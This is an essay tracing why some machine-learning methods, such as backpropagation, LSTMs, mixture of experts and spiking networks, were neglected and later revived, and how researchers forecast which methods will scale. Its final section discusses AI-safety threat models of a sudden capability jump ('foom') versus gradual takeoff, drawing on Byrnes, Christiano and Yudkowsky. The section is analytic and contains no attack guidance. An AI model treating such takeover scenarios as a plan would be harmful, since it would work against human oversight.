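An ordinary GPU gains little from silent units, so for a long time supporters could reasonably blame the hardware. That explanation is weaker now that chips designed for spiking units exist. IBM introduced TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking units, in 2014, and Intel followed with its Loihi chips. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of them into Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion units. Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm, reports that such chips have repeatedly failed to fulfill their early promise and have found little practical use despite billions of dollars of spending.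 An investor's overview is fair evidence that customers had not switched, though weak evidence about the technology itself.

The most ambitious recent attempt was SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights that a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025. They performed roughly as well as some open transformers. However, the group started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained on only about 150 billion more tokens, using GPUs. The results show that a trained model can still perform well after conversion to spikes, but not that a spiking network can learn as well from scratch. The large open models of 2026 with published designs, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, do not use spiking units.

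Engineers have built chips for spiking networks, but no one has trained such a network at full scale. The main potential advantage of spiking networks is lower energy use, so they could succeed in small battery-powered devices even if they never become the default for language or images.

### Counting revivals

Estimating the chance that a neglected method will revive requires deciding which methods have failed. On photographs, kernel machines clearly lost to rivals trained on the same images. Cyc received far more labour than planned and missed its own targets, though nobody compared it with language models in an open test. The original capsule routing lost at small scale, so there was little reason to fund a larger test. Newer capsule designs and spiking networks belong in a separate group, because nobody has trained them from scratch with the resources of a leading model.

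The closest thing to a base rate comes from research on "sleeping beauties", papers that hardly anyone cites for years before they suddenly become popular. In 2004 Anthony van Raan measured how often this happens and found that long, deep sleeps followed by a strong awakening are very rare. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues examined 22 million papers without setting a minimum length of sleep. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then measured how far the actual citations fell below it:

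delay score = sum over the years of (line − citations) / (citations, or 1 if there were none)

If a paper gets no citations for four years and eight in the fifth, a straight line from the first year's count to the fifth's runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. The paper falls below that line by 2, 4 and 6 citations in the second, third and fourth years, so its score is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is less exceptional than people had thought.

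Neither result shows how likely a neglected machine-learning method is to be revived. The share of all papers that become widely cited after long neglect probably understates that chance, because most papers don't describe a method that anyone could revive. Citations can also rise for historical reasons. People cite Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis today because backpropagation succeeded, but the thesis did not start the revival. Conversely, citations can hide neglect, since researchers could cite the 1997 LSTM paper for years without using the method.

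A better estimate would start with every method presented at a conference such as NIPS in 1990, identify those that most researchers ignored at the time, and count how many later became dominant. Nobody appears to have done this for machine learning.

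## What the cases share and where they differ

The table counts each delay from the method's first full statement to the year it became dominant in the task named.

| Method | First full statement | Dominant by | Delay (years) | Why researchers passed it over | What was missing | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | about 1986 (training neural networks) | 16 | Belief that neurons are all-or-nothing and that small steps get stuck | Mainly an audience | Nothing |
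| Statistical translation | 1988 | 2009 at the latest | 21 | Distrust of "crude force"; no better than hand-written rules | Translated text, computing power | Neural networks, from 2016 |
| Deep networks | 1986 | 2012 (speech) | 26 | Hard to train; support vector machines were easier and as accurate | Better starting weights and units, computing power | Nothing |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 (photographs) | 23 | Hand-designed features did better on small datasets | A million labelled photographs, GPUs | Nothing, but transformers now match them |
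| LSTM | 1997 | 2016 (translation) | 19 | Good results only on artificial tasks | CTC and stacked layers; for translation, computing power | The transformer, from 2017 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020 (language) | 3 | Few people did | Very little | Nothing, though some models add recurrent layers |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | about 2025 (largest open models) | 34 | Little use for so many weights; later, complexity | Data, balancing, efficient use of many chips | Nothing |

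The median delay is 21 years, but three of the delays are much shorter if counted from when the method was published in roughly the form that later became dominant. The delay falls to four years for backpropagation, eight for mixture of experts, and two for deep networks, counting from Glorot and Bengio's starting weights. Part of the apparent neglect was therefore time before the successful version had been published.

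The cases are also not independent. The last five methods all rely on backpropagation, and deep and convolutional networks both benefited from the same graphics chips, so an explanation that fits one tends to fit the other.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep networks. A special-purpose chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. For decades, ordinary processors improved so quickly and predictably that such a chip risked falling behind before it paid for itself, so machine-learning researchers treated hardware as something to work around.

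Ordinary processors had to fetch the numbers for a network's large multiplications from memory through a single narrow channel. Chips built for neural networks never found enough buyers, whereas GPUs already had a market in video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker also finds no programming language well suited to neural networks before MATLAB in 1992, which fits with LeCun having to write his own.

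A lack of computing power explains fairly well why convolutional networks for photographs were delayed, since an early-1990s workstation would have needed about 150 years to train AlexNet. It does not explain the delay for backpropagation, because a 1970 computer could have run the family-tree experiment in an hour or two. Statistical translation needed more text as well as faster machines.

Deep networks only partly fit this pattern. Hooker writes that it was impossible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, but LeCun did so in three days in 1989. Deep networks of logistic units still failed in 2010, even with a modern computer and unlimited examples. Even the cat network weakens her argument, because it shows that a rich company could run such an experiment without GPUs.

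Hardware luck may not fully explain the transformer's victory over the LSTM. GPUs suit the transformer much better, but a comparison by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that it would have had an advantage even on a machine that ran both equally well. They counted operations, which leaves out how efficiently a chip performs them, and the transformer still came out well ahead of their small, old-style LSTMs.

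Engineers can partly change how well a method suits the hardware. Mixture of experts is the best example, because it suited GPUs badly at first but became standard in the largest open models.

Hooker also claims that it will become more expensive to try methods that aren't yet established. A new chip only makes commercial sense if its use lasts more than about three years, so chip makers design for established methods. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, describe a feedback loop in which chips favour matrix multiplication, methods based on it dominate, and companies then build more chips for it. They recommend making AI chips more general, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics chips to scientific computing.

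They also observe that researchers now rewrite other problems as matrix multiplications to run them faster. Shazeer and colleagues did this when they gathered each expert's tokens into one large multiplication. Recurrent layers returned after researchers made a similar change, removing the gates that forced the layers to run one step at a time. So specialised chips have not stopped new architectures from spreading since 2020, but most of the computation in those that spread is large matrix multiplications. Spiking networks gain little from such chips, and nobody has trained one from scratch at full scale, so Hooker's worry may still be justified for ideas further from the mainstream.

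### Common principles

One critic of the hardware lottery argues that the winners are not arbitrary, because brains and today's networks follow the same general strategy, in which a large, flexible network learns to predict its input from a great deal of data. On this view, hardware determines how each carries out that strategy. A brain has only 10 to 20 watts and must learn from one experience at a time, so its connections are sparse and it runs the same circuits repeatedly to refine an answer. A GPU has plenty of power, but it works best on dense blocks of numbers and can multiply them faster than it can fetch them, so engineers use big grids of weights, many layers and large batches. Other chips would have led to methods that looked different but followed the same strategy.

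Recurrence and mixture of experts support this reply. In both cases the central idea survived while the details changed to suit the chip.

A principle this broad can fit almost any successful method after the fact. Kernel machines also learn from data, and spiking networks resemble the brain more closely than transformers do, yet neither became dominant. The reply also doesn't explain the timing, since any general principle behind convolutional networks was as valid in 1989 as in 2012.

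Hooker draws the opposite conclusion from the brain, which learns through local changes and from few labelled examples, using about as much power as an electric shaver. She thinks the next breakthrough may need an entirely different combination of method, software and hardware. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to build hardware suited to a very different method and use it to train a model at full scale.

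### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) emphasises the falling price of computation. A researcher's computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in knowledge of the subject. Over a longer period, the extra computation matters much more. At the pace before 2010, training compute grew 3.5-fold during a three-year project but 4,000-fold over 20 years. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off, partly because the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation. He says search and learning are the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

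The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a DARPA-sponsored contest in the 1970s.

Statistical translation and convolutional networks for photographs fit Sutton's account closely, because both beat systems that experts had designed by hand. In most of the other cases, the neglected method and its rival were both general learning methods. Support vector machines had less knowledge of images built in than convolutional networks did, and LSTMs and transformers learn from the same raw text. Sutton's rule is to prefer learning over built-in knowledge, but researchers can't use it to predict which of two learning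 methods will gain more from computation.

Built-in knowledge doesn't always hold a method back, either. Convolutional networks have more knowledge of images built in than transformers do, yet Smith and colleagues found that they kept up at very large scale. Sutton allows for this by listing convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks keep. His lesson then becomes a question of how much knowledge to build in, and he gives no way to measure that.

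Computation was also of little use to deep networks until researchers found suitable units and starting weights. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton accepts that researchers need new "fancy algorithms", but says these should scale with computation and not with human input.

A method only has to scale better than its rivals to become dominant. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* questions whether language models scale well at all. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%. The essay argues that in most fields, needing so much more for each visible improvement would be a sign that an approach was failing to scale. This is a fair criticism of how much compute language models need, but the LSTM, a rival method, had even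 lower returns.

### What Hooker and Sutton have said since

People often cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models, but he doubts that these models are a good example of the bitter lesson. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. He was more cautious in 2026, when The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* quoted him as saying that "we just have to see" whether another approach will replace them.

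Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge. So far, developers have taken Patel's route with some success by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. Sutton does credit systems that can test what they produce. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he counts AlphaProof, which works on mathematical proofs, and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of "true discovery".

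He nevertheless thinks today's methods need more than additional computing power. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and saying it needs fundamentally new ideas. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

Hooker has turned from hardware to the limits of making models larger. In 2020 she already cited an image network whose weights had nearly doubled for a gain of less than two percentage points. Her more recent paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that small models now often beat much larger ones. One of its examples, reported in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, is that Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. But BLOOM is older, so the comparison shows that training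 methods have improved, not that a larger model trained in the new way would be no better.

In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026), Hooker said that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year because the architecture is becoming saturated. In a later talk, *Adaption Labs* (Hooker, 2026), she predicted that leading laboratories would not manage even one more fourfold increase in pretraining size without a new architecture, though she accepted that the best models would remain large. The open models are consistent with this so far. Kimi K3 has 2.7 times as many weights as Kimi K2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many as V3, whereas GPT-3 had 117 times as many as GPT-2.

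Hooker and Sutton both have a commercial interest in the matter. Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, and Sutton's company, Oak Lab, are developing alternatives to the standard way of training large models.

### Which dismissals were reasonable

Some people rejected these methods because of their performance, and others rejected them on principle. The objections about performance were usually reasonable. Support vector machines and hand-designed filters gave better results on the small datasets of their time. It made sense to wait for LSTM to prove useful outside artificial tasks. Nobody in the 1990s had enough data to justify a mixture-of-experts model with billions of weights.

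The second kind of objection was much weaker, and no experiment could have answered it. Minsky told Werbos that neurons are all-or-nothing, which may matter to a theory of the brain but doesn't affect whether an algorithm works. A reviewer dismissed statistical translation because brute force "is not science", and other reviewers asked in 2012 why anyone would learn visual features instead of building them in.

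The cost of a persuasive experiment can be estimated for six of the methods. The table leaves out the transformer because few people dismissed it.

| Method | Experiment | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Learning the two family trees | An hour or two on a research computer of 1970 |
| Statistical translation | Learning from 40,000 pairs of sentences | Typing 1.6 million words, plus computer time |
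| Deep networks | A plain network trained on distorted digits | About two months on a 1990s processor |
| Convolutional networks | AlexNet's network on ImageNet | About a week on two GPUs, from about 2010 |
| LSTM | Stacked layers with CTC on the TIMIT recordings | 12 days on a good processor of 2005 |
| Mixture of experts | Experts between LSTM layers | 240 GPU-hours in 2017 |

These costs are misleadingly low because they apply only to a researcher who already knew what to do. A deep network also needed suitable starting weights, and the LSTM experiment was impossible before CTC, however fast the computer. *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, a forum comment, argues that working out how to scale a method up is itself an algorithmic innovation, and both cases support this.

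Of these cases, backpropagation and convolutional networks are the two where a modest experiment could most easily have changed the debate. A small demonstration by Werbos would have refuted the claim that nobody could train hidden layers, though not Minsky's doubts about large problems. The photographs, chips and most of the techniques needed to test convolutional networks were available by about 2010, so that opportunity went unused for only about two years.

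Affordable experiments helped much less when people doubted whether a method would keep improving at a far larger size. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that before GPT-3, many people, including the essay's author, expected diminishing or even negative returns from such a large increase in size. OpenAI tested this by training GPT-3, at an estimated cost of more than $12 million.

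## Predicting which methods will scale

Many laboratories can test a method at small scale, but few methods ever get a full-scale test, so someone has to predict which ones deserve it. Researchers have occasionally made such predictions publicly, with a date attached.

### Two wagers

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's group at Bell Labs, bet his colleague Vladimir Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why big networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005.

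Each man lost the bet he had proposed. There was no such theory in 2000, and in 2005 companies were using convolutional networks to read handwriting and detect faces. Vapnik came closer than this suggests, because most machine-learning researchers had dropped neural networks by then. If he had bet only that most researchers would drop them, he would have won, though the prediction would have looked foolish by 2012. Neither man bet on faster computers or larger datasets, which Hinton later named among the main things the networks had lacked.

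A more recent wager expires on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on that day, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the outcome on Manifold. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against him.

Rush explained his side of the bet in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model from a laboratory with a fairly small budget, and wanted to be optimistic about scientific exploration. But he already expected to lose, because companies have to plan very large models years ahead and so avoid major changes. Chip makers then build the transformer into their hardware, which makes alternatives harder to try. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science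 as about language processing.

With less than a month to go, Frankle is ahead on any ordinary reading of the terms. The architectures of the strongest closed models are unpublished, but all the strong open models in Tan and colleagues' comparison use some form of attention. The remaining doubt is about what counts as "Transformer-like". According to a Manifold user, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts if the experts are transformers. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers are harder to classify, since in some of them three quarters of the layers are recurrent. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

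This ambiguity may explain why forecasters disagreed so much. Manifold traders gave Frankle's side a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, stood at 90% in February 2025, though only 16 people had answered.

Theorists have tried to prove limits on how some methods scale. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a basic conjecture of complexity theory, is false. OpenAI's AI disproved that conjecture in October 2026 by refuting a weaker hypothesis that the conjecture implies. The proof therefore no longer rules out a faster way to compute attention, though the refutation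 doesn't supply one.

### Extrapolating from small experiments

The usual way to make a forecast is to run a method at several small sizes, fit a curve and extend it. Suppose method A has an error of C^(−0.05) and method B has an error of 1.2 × C^(−0.07), where C is the compute relative to the smallest test. B starts out 20% worse. The two errors are equal when

C^0.02 = 1.2, so C = 1.2^(1/0.02) = 1.2^50 ≈ 9,100

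B therefore overtakes A after about 9,100 times more compute. But if B's exponent is really 0.065, the difference between the exponents is 0.015 instead of 0.02, and B doesn't overtake A until compute has grown by a factor of 1.2^(1/0.015), or about 190,000.

| Compute | Error of A | Error of B, exponent 0.07 | Error of B, exponent 0.065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 1.021 | 1.033 |
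| 100 | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| 9,100 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| 190,000 | 0.545 | 0.512 | 0.545 |

If the smallest test costs $1,000, the curves cross at a run costing $9 million in one case and $190 million in the other. A researcher who stops at 10 times the compute has to tell these cases apart by a difference of about 1% in B's error, which grows to only 2% at 100 times. Changing only the random starting weights can easily shift the error by a noticeable fraction of that difference, and A's exponent is uncertain too.

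A laboratory can limit its losses by scaling up in stages. At 100 times the compute, B should be 9% worse than A if its exponent is 0.07, and 12% worse if it is 0.065. If B is still 20% worse, its exponent is no better than A's and the laboratory can stop. This works only if the curves keep their shape, but some methods train well at one size and break down at the next.

### Tests on transformer variants

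Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, checked whether small experiments can be used to pick the right architecture. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same web text. They trained each model further on language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests. The table compares the smallest and largest versions of five of the architectures.

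| Architecture | Loss, smallest | Loss, largest | SuperGLUE, smallest | SuperGLUE, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.49 | 56.9 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.55 | 57.1 | 78.3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.45 | 57.9 | 81.4 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.75 | 51.3 | 64.1 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.16 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, although it wasn't always the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, was slightly better at the smallest size and clearly worse at the largest. Lightweight convolutions, which mix information from nearby words, began with almost the same loss as the transformer and then fell far behind. The mixture of softmaxes, which changes only how the model turns its final numbers into word probabilities, kept a lower loss than the transformer,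 but its largest version needed about 75% more computation than the largest transformer. Banko and Brill had seen the ranking of methods change in a similar way in 2001, as they added text.

Judging MLP-Mixer by loss alone would have been misleading. This architecture replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions that is the same for every input. As it grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion weights, its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, another set of language tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3.

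Tay and colleagues advised caution about expensive runs on architectures that drastically change attention, and named Performer as a high risk. The advice was good for Performer, which uses linear attention, but it was a poor guide to later forms of linear attention, including the recurrent layers in many open models of 2026. These newer layers manage their memory better and are usually combined with ordinary attention.

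Many improvements also disappear when somebody else tries them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase and trained the resulting models with the same settings, mostly at about 223 million weights. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, and methods first developed in that same codebase.

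Programming mistakes could have produced this result, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. The six who replied all said it was correct. The fixed settings are a more serious worry because they suited the standard transformer. The Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, had a loss of 2.40 against 2.18 for the standard model after the same number of training steps, even though earlier work had presented it as an improvement.

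The test did identify some methods that later became common. Mixture of experts was one of the few larger changes that helped, and SwiGLU, a type of gated unit, also improved results. But Tay and colleagues, an overlapping group at Google, found that the Switch Transformer, which uses mixture of experts, improved much less steeply with compute than the standard Transformer, with a slope of 0.23 against 0.54. They warned that they had scaled up their largest Switch model badly, and it did worse than the next size down. The slope suggested that mixture of experts would scale poorly, but most of the largest open models now use it.

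Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the standard model three times with different random seeds to measure how much results vary by chance. Its average score on 12 tests was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After allowing for the number of changes tested, only two clearly improved the model, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, while five made it clearly worse.

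They then tried the more promising changes at 3 billion weights. One of the two winners failed to train with any of three random seeds. The other changes that had helped still did, but their ranking changed, which isn't surprising because the differences between them were close to the noise. The small test was therefore better at separating good changes from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

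The failures should be interpreted with the same caution as in 2021, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method. AttnRes, a new way of connecting layers that Moonshot's Kimi team proposed in 2026, lowered the score by 6 points, but its inventors may well have used settings that suited it better. Relying on loss was again risky, because replacing the softmax in attention with separate logistic functions raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the test score by 16 points.

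### Predicting results without an experiment

Even if small experiments are unreliable, experienced researchers might be able to sense which ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. The ideas in each pair shared a goal, such as making a model reason better, and the task was to say which one did better on most of the benchmarks.

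In one study, 25 researchers in language processing looked at 45 pairs of methods from topics they knew and predicted which method in each pair would perform better. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best person on each topic, selected afterwards using scores on these same questions, averaged only 60%.

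A language model did better after it was trained for the task. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4%), compared with 22 for the experts, so the gap could partly be luck. A larger test is more convincing. On 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge ended, the system was right 77% of the time, while the untrained model scored about 50%. The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it hadn't just learned that papers tend to favour their own method. On unpublished ideas its accuracy was 63.6%.

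Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model with only 8 billion weights scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test covers the same years as the training data, so it is weaker evidence that the model can predict future research, though they also tested it on recent results from other fields.

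These systems predict which idea did better in the experiments people ran, not whether the order would change with a thousand times more compute. A model trained on vision papers from 2005 to 2010 could have correctly learned that hand-designed filters beat convolutional networks on Caltech-101, but it would then have predicted the wrong winner on ImageNet with high confidence.

### Diffusion language models

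Several methods have serious supporters today, though most leading laboratories don't rely on them. One is the diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. In training, the program hides a random share of the tokens and the network predicts them from the rest. To write, the model starts with every position hidden, fills in the positions where its predictions are most probable, and repeats until none are left. It can be very fast because it can fill in several tokens per step. The network is usually a transformer, so Rush didn't know in 2022 whether he would win his bet if diffusion models prevailed.

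In February 2025 a group led from Renmin University in Beijing released LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. A few months earlier, Shen Nie and colleagues in the same group had found that the loss of such models fell with compute at about the same rate as an ordinary language model's, but that reaching the same loss took about 16 times as much compute. If the exponent is 0.05, as for method A, the diffusion model's loss is 15% higher at every compute budget. Because the two losses fall at about the same rate, more compute alone would not make diffusion dominant.

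Diffusion language models could become much more important if developers run out of new human-written text but still have more compute to use. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that these models keep learning from repeated text long after ordinary models have stopped, and overtake them when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. However, Zitian Gao and colleagues reported the same year that most of the benefit comes from hiding random tokens, and that dropout and a penalty on large weights have a similar effect. Ordinary models could therefore gain much of the same advantage by using these techniques.

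### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the model, changes all the weights in each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. Each weight then moves towards the values it had in the better copies:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

If a copy of the model with 0.01 added to a weight scores 62% and one with 0.01 subtracted scores 58%, the method increases that weight. It needs only forward passes, runs easily on many machines at once, and works with any score, including one with no useful gradient.

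Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant, a technology company, reported in 2025 that evolution strategies needed only about 30 copies to improve language models with billions of weights, and that the method beat standard reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. With a billion weights and 30 copies, the average direction is mostly noise, and its correlation with the true gradient is only about 0.0002. Perhaps a trained model can improve in so many directions that even a rough search finds some of them. In 2026 Immanuel Abdi and colleagues confirmed that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but found that the models lost more of their earlier abilities.

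These experiments began with models already trained with backpropagation. They support evolution strategies as an alternative to reinforcement learning in the last stage of training, but provide little evidence about whether the method could replace backpropagation in the first stage.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta to pursue a more radical alternative and now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In his interview with Mitchell, he said that language models are "sucking the air out of the room" in AI research. He wants systems that learn a world model, which predicts how an action will change the state of the world. Such a system could predict the outcomes of several sequences of actions and choose the sequence that best meets its goal.

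Yann LeCun's main technical claim is that a system shouldn't predict every detail. A driver needs to know what the other cars will do, but nobody can predict how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. In his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns the full picture or video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a version with parts missing or distorted. A third network predicts the first list from the second. Training compares the predicted list with the actual one instead of comparing pixels, so the networks can ignore details such as the leaves. The networks could also produce the same list for every picture, which would make the predictions accurate but the lists useless, so the training method has to prevent that.

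LeCun's evidence is strongest for images. He told Mitchell that networks trained in related ways without labels now give better features for recognising objects than any network trained with labels. He also has some evidence for planning. In 2025 his group at Meta trained the model V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory it hadn't seen. He argues that today's methods must be missing something, because a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and no AI system can.

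Some of his negative predictions look weaker. He said that predicting what happens next in a video by generating every detail doesn't work, but in August 2025 Google DeepMind released Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move around in for several minutes. He has also long described reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake, too inefficient to do most of the learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train largely with reinforcement learning. But those models still get most of their knowledge from predicting text, so he may be partly right about reinforcement learning.

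Researchers can't yet calculate how much compute world models would need to overtake language models, because no shared measure of error exists for tracking both a language model and a robot planner as compute grows. Diffusion language models can be compared with ordinary ones by measuring their error on the same text.

### Could a neglected method cause a sudden jump?

For AI safety, the important question is whether a method that now looks unpromising could suddenly produce very powerful systems. In one old scenario, a small team's program goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Most people who work on language models now find this implausible, but Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, defends a version of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

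He starts from the human brain, which learns new skills and invents new technology on about 20 watts. He thinks this shows that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, and that language models don't use it. He also expects little warning before such a method leads to superintelligence. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, but a method that had to work everything out for itself would be useless until it got good at this. By then, it might need only a little more research to get there.

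Such a method could still be undiscovered, though one might expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology rarely arrives suddenly, years after it became possible, but he gives examples that did, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. The first demonstrations of backpropagation and the right starting weights for deep networks are better examples from machine learning, since both could have come years earlier.

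But none of the methods that succeeded late caused the kind of jump Byrnes fears. Backpropagation first worked on toy problems, and the 2014 LSTM translator still lost to the best statistical system. AlexNet brought a sudden improvement, but only in recognising objects in photographs, and further progress took years of growth in compute and data.

That delay might be much shorter today. When training compute doubled every 20 months, a researcher whose method needed 9,100 times more compute had to wait 22 years for it. If compute doubles every six months, the wait is under seven years. A company that already owns enormous data centres need not wait, and could take a method from a small experiment to a full-sized run in months. A jump is therefore more plausible now than it was in 1986 or 2012, at least for a company with a large stock of chips.

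Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" and in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the sudden scenario (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. The prospect of profit will attract competitors, who will search for the missing improvements and leave few large ones undiscovered. Big jumps tend to happen in areas where few people are searching. Even his gradual scenario is fast, with the world economy doubling in four years before it first doubles in one.

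The disagreement depends partly on how crowded AI research is. The field has far more money and people than neural-network research had in 1995, which favours Christiano's view. But if nearly all researchers work on the same kind of model, as LeCun complains and Rush predicted, the alternatives may be as neglected as ever.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the closest recent test. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies gained a great deal from it in 2024 and 2025 using a fraction of their total training compute, while compute grew no faster than before. The new training method thus sped up progress, as Epoch AI also found, but over a series of models rather than in one leap. Several companies soon adopted it, as Christiano's argument would suggest.

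Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The guess in *My picture of the present in AI* is that it accounts for 60% to 80% of overall progress. Estimates of its speed range from about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to 16- to 60-fold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The higher figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Some of that fall can come from training a small model on a larger one's answers, which doesn't help anyone reach a new level first.

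If better methods matter more than larger training runs, limits on the size of those runs would give less protection against a surprise. Even so, a small team would not necessarily find it easy to cause one. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that show which ideas work. A team with little compute would have to find a method that needs few such experiments. But the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, was modest in small experiments and grew with every increase in compute.
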